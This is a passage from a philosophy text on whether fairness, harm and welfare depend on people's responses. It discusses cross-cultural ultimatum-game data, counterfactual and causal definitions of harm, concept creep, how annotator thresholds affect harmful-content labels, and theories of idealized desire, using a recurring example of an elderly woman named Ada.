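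Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In all, 564 pairs played it once, anonymously, for at least a day's local wages. Some of the results were:

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | 4 of 20, all invented by the researcher |
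| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Tsimane players accepted every offer of 30% or less, and nearly half of the offers they received were that low. The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused smaller ones. Henrich and colleagues suggest that this reflects life in Au and Gnau villages, where people who accept a large gift take on a debt and a lower status. In Lamalera, where the average offer was highest, whaling crews divide each catch into fixed shares for the hunters and many others.

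A player's sex, age and wealth did not consistently predict what they offered. Average offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and cooperated more outside the family, and these two factors together explained 47% of the variation between societies. However, the researchers ranked the societies on both factors largely by their own judgment.

Proposers' guesses about what responders would refuse cannot explain all the differences in their offers. The Quichua live alongside the Achuar and often marry them, and the researcher paired players from the two groups at random. Proposers in both groups therefore faced the same risk of refusal, yet the Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. Three societies also played the *dictator game*, in which the other player has to take whatever the proposer gives. The Orma of Kenya gave 31% on average, the Hadza 20% and the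 Tsimane 32%. These averages were 60% to 86% of what each group had offered when the other player could refuse.

The results are good evidence that different norms are in force in different places, but weaker evidence about what people think is fair. A Machiguenga player who offered 15% may have thought it was a fair share, or may not have thought fairness was relevant. The results also don't settle whether 15% is fair, because a conventionalist and Cohen could both accept the figures in the table. The conventionalist can say that 15% is fair among the Machiguenga, and Cohen could say that justice doesn't vary with local custom.

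In a dictator game, Bicchieri and Xiao (2007), in *Do the right thing*, shifted proposers' expectations toward either selfishness or fairness. When proposers expected others to do one thing but approve of another, only what they expected others to do significantly predicted how much they gave. So if Ada's children keep to the 70–30 split, they may do so because everyone else does, whatever they believe their neighbors think is right.

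In *Behaving as Expected*, Bicchieri and Chavez varied what players in an ultimatum game knew about the offers open to the proposer. The players' behavior and their views of what was fair both changed with their normative expectations. A conventionalist can take this as a sign that fairness depends on what people expect of one another. But the fairness of an offer may also depend on what else the proposer could have offered. If so, a responder is wrong if she thinks a small offer is fair because she doesn't know that the proposer could have offered half.

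## Harm as loss of welfare, and where its boundary is drawn

The carer who told Ada's friend that Ada was asleep may have harmed Ada, even though Ada never found out. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, makes the comparison more exact: we look at the possible situation that is closest to the real one except that the act does not happen. With $V$ for the subject's welfare, the size of the harm is

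$$\max\{0,\ V(\text{without the act}) - V(\text{with the act})\}$$

Any response that helps make up $V$ therefore helps make up harm. Suppose Ada's friend talks mostly about her hip, so that Ada enjoyed the afternoon at 8 out of 10 without the call and would have enjoyed it at 7 with it. A hedonist will conclude that the carer's lie did no harm. But if welfare is the response Ada would have if she knew all the facts, the afternoon she had was worth only 4. An afternoon with the call might have been worth 9, in which case the lie reduced her welfare by 5 points. If she had quarreled with her friend and wanted no calls, the same lie might have done her no harm.

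A judgment about harm compares a person's welfare after what happened with what it would have been otherwise. If Ada's daughter rates every afternoon one point too low, the error cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other, but an error in only one of the two ratings remains. Ada has much less authority about whether she was harmed than about how she feels, because she can only guess how she would have felt after a conversation she didn't have.

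### Heart attacks and golf clubs

The philosopher Ben Bradley pointed out two serious problems with the account. In his example of *preemption*, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, and the account implies that it did not harm him. The account also implies harm where there seems to be none. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but Batman has only failed to benefit him. Bradley concluded that the notion of harm should "go the way of phlogiston", as *A Simple Analysis of Harm* quotes him, meaning that ethics should drop it as chemistry dropped an imaginary substance.

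*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) deals with preemption with a better test for causes, one that lets us hold some facts fixed as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

For the golf clubs, they add a *default utility* $d$, a level of welfare against which to compare the outcome. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

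- the outcome is worse for her than the default, $u(o) < d$;
- the act, in contrast to some alternative, caused this outcome in place of a better one.

Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so his default is to be without them and the first condition fails. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought clubs for Robin, his caddie, at the start of every season, Robin's default would plausibly be higher, and Batman would harm Robin by keeping the clubs.

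Richens and colleagues choose a default *action* $\bar a$ instead, such as giving a patient a placebo. They measure the harm of an action $a$ that led to outcome $y$ in circumstances $x$ as

$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\ \max\{0,\ U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

Here $y^*$ ranges over the outcomes the default action might have had, and $U$ is the person's utility. The formula weights each possible loss by its probability, given what actually happened. The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

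| | Survive | Survive, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have survived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | | |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The survival rates are the same, so we can't distinguish the treatments by these rates alone. If we know how each treatment works, we can see that only the second kills people who would have lived. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting $\lambda h$ from the utility of each outcome, which favors Treatment 1 for any positive $\lambda$.

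The two kinds of default can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm. Beckers and colleagues object that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. Their own definition can count this as harm, because the patient can end up below the default utility whatever the default action was. They seem right about this case, but somebody still has to decide how well off the patient would be by default, and they offer no general method for doing so. They regard this as an advantage. When people disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain does harm, for example, the definition traces the disagreement to their choice of default.

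### The default and the threshold

People's responses can affect harm a second time through the default. If a customer in the United States leaves no tip, Beckers and colleagues are willing to say that this harms the waiter, who almost always receives one and depends on it. Leaving no tip does not harm a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one. The causes and utilities could be the same in both restaurants, and the difference in harm comes from what people there usually do and expect.

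The same applies to Ada if her carer never thinks of telephoning the friend. Ada would have been better off with the call, but the omission harms her only if the default includes one, perhaps because the care plan promises a call every Tuesday. Expectations alone cannot set the default, because then a care home could stop harming its residents by neglecting them until nobody expected anything better. More plausibly, the default depends partly on what residents are owed, and people can be wrong about that even when they all agree.

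Whether an act counts as harm also depends on whose utility is used. Beckers and colleagues usually use the subject's, but suggest that the parent's may be appropriate when a parent refuses a child ice cream. That would make an overseer's response part of the harm itself.

We also have to decide which losses to call harm, since a person can be disappointed or insulted without being harmed in any sense the law should cover. For the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, a person is harmed in the usual legal sense only when somebody invades one of her interests, the things in which she has a stake. An earthquake can harm people in the everyday sense but not in this one, because nobody has invaded their interests. If Ada's friend forgot to ring, Ada's disappointment would lower her welfare but would not be a harm in this legal sense either.

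Feinberg treats offense separately from harm. Offense is an unpleasant experience, such as disgust, shame or anxiety, and a person can be offended without good reason. This makes offense directly response-dependent. If the carer calls the woman next door "old girl" and she is upset for days, she is offended even if everyone else finds the phrase harmless. She may also be harmed if she is so upset that she stops going to meals. Because almost anything might offend somebody, Feinberg limits the offenses that a state may punish. Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5* list his conditions, including that the behavior must violate someone's rights and that the offense must be serious. Judging what is serious requires a threshold, and experiments suggest that people's thresholds change.

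### When bad cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other group, that share stayed at half for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, students in the second group were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers had hardly changed.

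The effect persisted when the change was sudden, when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told students to answer consistently and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common, the students' category of blue shrank.

In the ethical version, 84 students played members of a review board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using other people's average ratings. One ambiguous proposal would give participants a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. Unethical proposals made up a third of the first 96 for everyone, but their share then fell to about 4% for one group. That group became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the group whose share stayed constant did not.

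In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) describe a leading explanation of the effect: people judge each case by its position among the cases they have recently seen. An itchy plant, for example, looks worse after a run of harmless questionnaires. In support, they cite a later study by Levari in which the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. This kept the ambiguous cases in the same relative position, and the effect shrank or vanished. Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal, because other researchers have found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

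In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam described a much slower change, which he called *concept creep*. He argued that psychologists' concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, addiction, prejudice and mental disorder had widened to include both new kinds of case and milder ones. In the 1970s, according to *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, bullying meant intentional, repeated aggression among children against someone with less power. It later included adults at work, shunning and online abuse, as well as acts that were unintentional, happened once or targeted someone of equal power.

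The evidence is better for new kinds of case than for milder ones. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reviews studies of large collections of text. Some found that addiction, bullying and trauma had broadened within academic psychology. Others tested whether words such as anxiety, grief and trauma now appear in less emotionally intense contexts, with mixed results.

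### Did people make a mistake, or did the boundary move?

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular views of society's growing attention to harm. One is that people are noticing harms they used to ignore or tolerate, and the other is that they have become oversensitive. A third possibility is that the word has changed its meaning. If so, people who called fewer things bullying in 1975 were not wrong about bullying as they understood it.

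Levari and colleagues remark that a question like "Is this proposal acceptable?" has no "objectively correct" answer, but also conclude that people's concepts changed when they should not have. These claims are compatible. The itchy plant would have caused as much itching at the end of the session as at the beginning, and participants' rights had not changed. If a review board should apply one standard all day, then it makes a mistake when it accepts a proposal in the morning and rejects an equally bad one in the afternoon, even if nobody can say which decision was wrong.

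The best evidence of error is that students failed to answer consistently even when they were trying to. But that experiment used dots, and reviewers of ethical proposals might defend their later decisions. We could show these reviewers their early and late decisions side by side. If they withdrew the later ones, or if their standard relaxed again once bad proposals became common, that would favor error. If they stood by the stricter standard, gave reasons for it and applied it to the old cases too, the shift would look more like a considered change.

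Feedback also changes the effect, but this is weaker evidence of error than it may appear. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dots experiment and told people after each answer whether they were right. With feedback, the category narrowed as blue dots became rare, whereas without feedback it widened. But the "right" answers depended on an arbitrary line the researchers drew through the middle of the range. Feedback can hold people closer to a chosen standard without showing that the standard is correct, and here it made them too reluctant to say "blue". The widening may also be less common in practical work. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review tasks such as spotting road hazards, where withholding feedback removed this reluctance but did not reliably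 widen the category.

Concept creep is harder to call a mistake, because it took decades and people can give reasons for it. If shunning lowers children's welfare as much as hitting does, the older concept of bullying left out a real harm. Researchers could test this by measuring how shunned children fare, but not by counting how often people use the word "bullying". The concept may also have changed in kind. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* reports Haslam's suggestion that the victim's perception has become decisive in whether something is bullying, which would make bullying more response-dependent than it was.

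Calling something harmful might make it more harmful. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* discusses the hypothesis that people who learn to see their troubles as signs of mental disorder experience them as more severe and suffer extra distress. If so, later judges could be right that there is more harm, partly because judging that way had added to it. Researchers could test this by giving similar people different descriptions of the same experience and comparing their distress.

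### What a majority vote assumes

People who build filters for harmful text usually ask several raters to label each item, then keep the majority's answer. We can represent rater $i$ as calling text $x$ harmful when

$$D_i(x) + \varepsilon_i > t_i$$

where $D_i(x)$ is how much damage she thinks the text does, $\varepsilon_i$ is a slip such as a misreading, and $t_i$ is her threshold. If raters differ only in their slips, and slips are independent and usually small, a majority vote is a good way to remove them. If they differ only in their thresholds, it gives the answer of the rater whose threshold is in the middle, and more raters won't make that threshold any more correct.

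People seem to have different thresholds for harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, the four raters' median scores for harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4. But they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. When they had to label the models' responses as either harmful or safe, they disagreed on 143 of 525.

When annotators disagree, it is often impossible to tell whether they have different thresholds or one of them made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset in which three people labeled each post and disagreed mostly about whether posts were hateful or merely offensive. A two-to-one split there might reflect different values, or one person might have misread the post. *ToxiREX* (2026) tries to separate such cases by reviewing the disagreements in another dataset. Its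 annotators marked some as errors and others as only apparent disagreements, because both answers were correct. Some followed from an earlier disagreement about the same comment, and others fit none of these categories.

Raters' backgrounds explain part of the difference. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that most demographic groups consider some content unsafe that the majority labels safe, so a model trained on the majority's labels would not learn these groups' objections. But the differences can be small. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, political ideology was only weakly associated with who labeled a post as hate speech (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). Members of the same group also disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing insiders with outsiders misses disagreement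 within communities about slurs that some members have reclaimed.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) reviews methods that keep the full distribution of labels or let developers choose the makeup of a "jury" of raters. These methods preserve information that a majority vote discards, but they do not determine whose response matters. Suppose seven of Ada's neighbors label "old girl" harmless and three label it harmful. Some of them are wrong if they are all predicting how one particular resident would take it. But if each is reporting how she would take it herself, all ten can be right, and the carer needs to know which three would find it harmful.

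## Moving from actual to informed judgment

A neighbor who says the phrase "old girl" is harmless may have answered in a hurry, after drinking, or because the carer was standing beside her. She may not have imagined hearing it every morning from somebody who helps her dress. If her current answer settles whether the phrase would harm her, none of this matters, and she would gain nothing by reconsidering.

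*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes this complaint about the crudest kind of moral relativism, on which an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. On that view, any attitude you hold is correct for you, so you can never make moral progress. A theory on which whatever Ada now wants is good for her has the same defect.

Most response-dependent theories therefore *idealize*, which means they count only the responses people would have under better conditions. Kawall (2004), in *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty*, illustrates this with a theory on which a joke is funny if the comedian John Cleese would find it funny. We wouldn't want his verdict if he were very drunk, distracted, or threatened with harm for laughing, or if he didn't recognize all the references. If none of these problems applies and he laughs, Kawall thinks we have no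 grounds for faulting his judgment.

Desires need similar treatment. Sobel points out that someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it but still benefit from eating some because she would love it.

### Four sets of conditions

In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that ethical statements are about how an *ideal observer* would react. This observer has six characteristics:

- he knows every fact that is not itself an ethical fact;
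- he is *omnipercipient*, able to imagine all these facts vividly and at once;
- he is disinterested, with no special concern for any particular person;
- he is dispassionate, free of emotions like jealousy toward particular people;
- he is consistent;
- he is otherwise a normal human being.

Firth excluded ethical facts from what his observer knows in order to avoid circularity. An observer who already knew that an act was right would approve of it for that reason, so the approval could not be what made it right. Kawall's version adds that the observer must be virtuous, and he accepts that this requires a separate account of the virtues, for instance as the traits a person needs for a flourishing life. Without one, his theory would face the problem Wright found with "morally suitable" judges.

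Firth's observer is better suited to judging whether the carer wronged Ada than whether Ada's afternoon went well. Her stake in her friendship is what matters to her welfare, and he does not share that stake. The other three proposals can keep Ada as the judge and improve the position from which she judges.

In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that the name is misleading because Brandt kept only the parts of therapy that present people with facts and logic. The person repeatedly reminds herself of the relevant available information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence her with their prestige, evaluative language, or rewards and punishments, and she may not artificially put herself in a particular mood, such as relaxation. A desire is rational if it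 would survive or result from this procedure, and irrational if it would not survive it. Suppose Ada wants to cut off a friend who she thinks has forgotten her. Vividly reminding herself that the friend telephoned would probably end that desire.

Brandt acknowledged that people learn some likes and dislikes so firmly in childhood that no amount of information removes them, and he was content to call these rational. Sennett objects that the rational desires would then include those of an alcoholic who fully understands that he lost his family and his job because of his drinking. He suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that information neither strengthens nor weakens. This seems sensible, but it leaves open whether satisfying such a desire is good for the person.

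David Lewis (2009) proposes in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, that our values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and accurately as possible. Sobel stresses that this requires accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. To find out whether Ada would value a talk with her friend, we would want her to imagine the talk itself, including the part about the hip, but she would not need to know how telephones work.

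Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, requires much more. He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete information about A's own body, mind, circumstances and history and about the laws of nature, and flawless reasoning about how to achieve A's ends. Railton calls this idealized person A+. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids and how much better they would make him feel.

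The proposals do not repair every fault equally well:

| | Ignorance | Haste | Intoxication | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firth** | Knows all non-ethical facts | Has them all in mind at once | Is in a normal state | Has no personal stake or attachment to exploit |
| **Brandt** | Uses all relevant available facts | Repeats them | Chooses an appropriate time | Excludes pressure now, but not the effects of early training |
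| **Lewis** | Imagines the option accurately | Imagines it fully | Excluded if it impairs imagination | Excluded if it relies on a false picture |
| **Railton** | Knows all the facts about himself and his situation | Has unlimited powers of thought | Has no defects in reasoning | Excluded if the informed self would reject the resulting desire |

Of these faults, manipulation is the hardest to correct with information. If Ada had learned from years in a bad care home to want very little, she might have no false beliefs about her afternoons and be able to imagine better ones, yet still not want them. To address cases like this, Sumner requires that satisfaction be autonomous as well as informed.

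### What would an Ada who knew everything want?

The simplest way to idealize Ada's desires is to say:

$$x \text{ is good for Ada} \iff \text{Ada would want } x \text{ if she were fully informed}$$

Now let $x$ be Ada's learning that her friend telephoned. This would probably be good for her, since she could ring back. But a fully informed Ada already knows about the call and doesn't need to be told. The equation therefore implies that learning about it, or anything else she doesn't know, would do the real Ada no good. Philosophers call this mistake the *conditional fallacy*, which is explaining how things are by what would happen under some condition, when bringing about that condition would change the thing being explained. Wright's chameleon, which turns green when somebody switches on the light to look at it, raises the same problem for color.

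Railton avoids the mistake by asking what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation, rather than what A+ wants for himself. An informed Ada does not want to learn about the call, but she can want the uninformed Ada to learn about it.

*Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2026) retells a squash example that the philosopher Michael Smith uses to distinguish following a fully rational self's example from taking its advice. A player loses so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. If the real player did the same, he might get close enough to swing. If he asked his rational self for advice, that self would tell him to leave the court politely. Smith (2009) builds this distinction into his definition of what is desirable, which is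 what a person would want to happen in certain circumstances if she were fully rational, even if she is not fully rational in those circumstances.

The formula for welfare given earlier, $V = R(s, x, c^*)$, needs the same repair. It took the subject's own response under favorable conditions, and so it scored Ada's afternoon at 4, because that is how she would have felt about it if she had known about the call. But the real Ada did not know. We can write instead

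$$V = R(s^+;\ x \text{ happening to } s \text{ in } c)$$

where $s^+$ is the informed subject and $c$ the conditions the actual subject is in. The informed Ada is now assessing an afternoon in which an uninformed Ada enjoyed the roadworks and missed a conversation she would have welcomed. She might give it a 6. The condition gap then shrinks from 4 points to 2, and the daughter's rating of 9 is off by 3 and not 5.

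The informed Ada is supposed to advise somebody very different from herself, and Railton concedes that she may be psychologically unable to set aside her own wants while doing so. After imagining every life open to her, she might have lost all interest in roadworks and underrate what they do for the woman at the window. Railton calls this a *measurement problem* because the process meant to reveal a person's interests may disturb them. He adds that ordinary surveys have the same problem, because people's preferences can shift when they stop to think about them.

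Jurjako reports a related objection from Regan Reitsma. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic, but the glass in front of him contains petrol. If he began to consider how dishonest bar staff can be, he might become too frightened ever to drink in a bar again. It is hard to see why the aversion he would then have should determine what he has reason to do now. Jurjako answers that the informed man advises the actual man, who isn't frightened. This works if the informed man can keep his own fear out of the advice, which Railton was unsure about.

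On Railton's repair, a person may also be better off without some of the information that goes into the standard. Ada's memory is poor, and the informed Ada may foresee that the news would upset her for days, though by morning she would have forgotten why she should ring back. She might then want the carer to arrange another call and say nothing about the first.

### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) challenges anyone who thinks that responses constitute value and then counts only idealized ones. Sobel sets out the challenge at length, and we can break it into steps:

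1. Anyone who replaces actual responses with idealized ones needs a reason for doing so.
2. The natural reason is that better conditions make a response a more reliable guide to an independent fact. We check that a watch has a charged battery because the time does not depend on the watch.
3. If the response makes the fact what it is, there is no independent fact for it to be a guide to. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong.
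4. Someone who thinks that responses constitute value therefore cannot idealize for the natural reason.
5. It is not enough that idealizing gives plausible answers, because people could construct many different theories to fit those answers.
6. The ideas that attract people to response-dependence favor actual responses. Railton, for example, wanted a person's good to be something that engages her, and Enoch takes this to mean the person as she actually is.
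7. Without some other reason, idealizing is an ad hoc way of getting the right answers.

If Enoch is right, these theorists must either accept that drinking soap is good for the man who wants to, or admit that value never depended on responses. Some philosophers think theories of welfare don't need idealization, and *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) names Lin as one of them.

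Enoch considers the defense that people already idealize in everyday life, since someone unsure whether a thing would be good for her tries to imagine it more fully. He replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He exempts theorists who openly propose to revise that assumption. Sobel observes that many leading idealizers, including Lewis and Railton, presented their theories as revisions of this kind, so Enoch's challenge applies to fewer theorists than it first seems to.

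Railton avoids the problem in another way. On his theory, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and his surroundings, and Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink them because of those same facts. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to an expert who puts the chance of a radioactive decay at one in five because the laws of physics make it one in five. Better information then helps Lonnie-Plus to want what is already good for Lonnie. The drawback is that Lonnie-Plus's wanting no longer makes anything good, which puts Railton nearer to Socrates than to Euthyphro. Lonnie's own responses still matter, but only as part of the facts, because what is good for him depends on what he can learn to like and how it would make him feel.

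### Wanting a thing as it really is

Sobel's own reply is that Enoch overlooked the obvious reason for idealizing, which is that people can be wrong about what the things they desire are like. If Ada wants to move in with her son because she imagines a quiet house, and the house is noisy, her desire is in a sense not for living there as it really would be. Information would correct her picture of what she wants. Sobel quotes Henry Sidgwick, who wanted the person desiring something to have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like.

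To show that this involves no hidden standard of value, Sobel describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers let her cleanse her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first spoonful. They can run the test double-blind, without any view about which flavor she ought to prefer. The independent fact these conditions help her track is what each flavor is like, not which flavor is best. So a theorist can accept Enoch's second step and still deny the fourth.

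Kawall gives a similar answer to the objection that ideal observers condemn torturing puppies only because they detect that suffering is already bad. Following Hallvard Lillehammer, he suggests that someone who knows the options can favor one for its ordinary characteristics, as people favor a joke because it gives them pleasure.

Sobel also rejects Enoch's sixth step. He argues that nobody feels alienated from a good thing merely because she didn't know she would like it, and that people who ask locals where to eat don't regard the resulting desires as foreign to them. Actual desires, by contrast, can include cravings the person wishes she did not have. He adds that anyone rigging a theory to give certain answers would be unlikely to choose a standard whose answers are so hard to find out.

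This seems to me a good defense of only one kind of condition, that the person have accurate information about the object and imagine it vividly. It does not justify Firth's requirement of impartiality, since a person can forecast two outcomes perfectly and still prefer the one that favors her brother. It justifies requiring sobriety only to the extent that drink distorts the forecast. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have failed to see that idealization can play very different roles in these theories. His own requirement that a person's beliefs about her good be coherent would need a different defense from Sobel's.

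Sobel's reply also requires us to say what Ada was responding to. If it was two hours at the window, she knew exactly what they were like and there is nothing to correct. But if it was an afternoon on which her friend telephoned and the carer lied, she was badly wrong about it.

One might also doubt that the ice cream test changes what the taster wants. Perhaps she wanted an enjoyable flavor all along and only learns from the test which one that is. Likewise, the man with the petrol wants gin, and drinking petrol won't satisfy him, so we can explain his mistake by his actual desire. Donald Hubin defends actual desires in roughly this way. Sobel replies that Enoch cannot use this defense, since Enoch thinks that favoring some actual desires over others also needs a justification. This is a fair reply to Enoch, but it gives no reason to prefer Sobel's theory to Hubin's.

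Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, where he again objects that theorists rarely count all of our actual responses and instead privilege some of them. The complaint still has some force against Sobel. Even if informed desires fit their objects better, we can ask why that should give them more authority over a person's good. Sobel's answer will satisfy readers who find this obvious, but others will suspect that it relies on an independent value. *On the limits of idealized values* takes a deflationary view. It accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much to defer to a hypothetical version of themselves, but it doubts that such a version provides a privileged and authoritative standard.

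### The comparison with color

Jurjako defends idealization by comparing reasons with colors. On his theory, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed, when rational, to do it because of that fact. Suppose being green consists in looking green to ordinary people in normal light. Lettuce can still look the wrong color under a red lamp, even though only people's responses make it green. We specify normal light to distinguish how a thing looks from how it is. Jurjako thinks an account of reasons should idealize for the same purpose, so that people can be mistaken about their reasons.

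Jurjako offers two versions of this defense. In the first, he accepts that people ordinarily think of reasons as independent of anyone's responses, but proposes revising that view, as some philosophers have revised their view of color because of the science of vision. In the second, he denies that people clearly think this, and cites studies of how ordinary people talk about morality. Attila Tanyi objects to the first version, arguing that little changes if colors turn out to depend on us, whereas reasons might lose their authority if they did. Jurjako replies that his theory explains reasons through rationality, which already sets standards that people can fail to meet.

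The comparison shows that responses can constitute a property even if some actual responses don't count. This weakens Enoch's third step, because a response that helps make the fact in one light can be wrong about it in another. But requiring that error be possible isn't enough to determine which conditions to choose, since even an arbitrary condition, such as counting only what Ada would want on Thursdays, would allow her to be wrong on other days.

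With color, practice narrows the choice because, on Pettit's account, people discount looks that conflict with the rest. They also see things in daylight all the time, but nobody has ever been in the position of Firth's observer or Lonnie-Plus. A modest idealization of welfare could copy this practice by excluding only the conditions that people themselves discount, such as being drunk or misinformed. Connie Rosati's theory, as Sobel describes it, is somewhat like this, since it uses conditions that the person finds authoritative when she is sober and aware. Such a theory would require Ada's daughter to imagine less than Railton's does. But a person might not discount the right things if others have taught her to trust them too much.

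### A standard nobody can observe

Idealizing makes it possible for Ada and everyone else to be wrong about her afternoon. If her actual response settles the matter, her daughter can in principle find the answer by asking at the right moment, but if the informed Ada's response settles it, her daughter can't ask because the informed Ada is hypothetical. Critics often complain that we could know very little about what such a person would want. Sobel mentions this complaint but does not claim to answer it. It is also unclear whether the informed Ada would give a single answer.

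However, we can get some evidence of whether something meets this standard. Railton describes a second traveler, Tad, who is as dehydrated as Lonnie but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton expects people to do better in general when their wants match their informed interests, and he points out that merely believing they matched would not have helped Lonnie. Ada's daughter could arrange regular calls from the friend and see how her mother is after a month. If Ada were doing well, that would be evidence, but not proof, that the calls were in her interest, because Railton only expects informed wants and felt wellbeing to go together and does not define one by the other.

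She could also tell Ada about Tuesday's call and ask her to rate the afternoon again. Ada's new rating would be better informed, but it would partly reflect her distress at having just found out that the carer lied. She felt none of that distress while she was watching the roadworks.

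## Whether ideal conditions yield a single answer

So far we have assumed that the informed Ada has only one opinion about each thing. Suppose her daughter wants to know whether Ada would be better off at home or in her son's house. There are many ways to inform Ada about the two, and her conclusion might depend on which way we choose. Between 1988 and 1995, four philosophers raised objections of roughly this kind to theories like Brandt's and Railton's.

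### Comparing lives from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable, though he later defended idealization against Enoch. The two positions are compatible, since more information could improve a desire even if nobody could have all of it at once.

To compare two lives, the informed Ada has to know what each would be like for her. A description may not be enough, because people seem to learn some things only by experiencing them. So perhaps she has to live both lives. But remembering the first would change how she experiences the second.

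Suppose Ada would give home a 7 and her son's house a 6 if she came to each fresh. After months of quiet at home, her grandchildren's noise grates on her, and she rates her son's house 2 points lower. After months in his full house, home feels empty, and she rates it 3 points lower.

| Order | Home | Son's house | Ada prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home first | 7 | 4 | Home |
| Son's house first | 4 | 6 | Son's house |

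Ada has lived both lives in each case and isn't mistaken about either. We could average the scores from the two orders, which gives home 5.5 and the house 5. But if the emptiness took 5 points off home instead of 3, home would average only 4.5 and the house would score higher, even though someone who came to either place fresh would like it as much as before.

Sobel also considers making the informed person forget each life before starting the next, then restoring all the memories at the end. Ada would still rate the lives 7 and 6, but she would give the 7 after growing used to quiet and the 6 after growing used to company. Once she has both sets of memories, she has to compare the lives from some outlook of her own, and it isn't clear which outlook that should be. A hedonist has less trouble here, because Ada would only need to report how much she enjoyed each life, not which one she prefers.

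*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, replies that Sobel expects too much, because he requires a judge who never errs and no ethical theory could supply one. This is a good reply if the informed Ada's preference is evidence about something else, such as her enjoyment. It is less helpful if her preference is what makes one life better for her, because then neither row of the table can be an error.

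Another reply is that Ada doesn't need to live the lives at all. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that he would think heroin was an excellent idea if he became an addict, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather use his current values to judge an accurate forecast of each life. This removes the order effect, but it works less well for cases like Sobel's pineapple.

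### Would Ada listen to her informed self?

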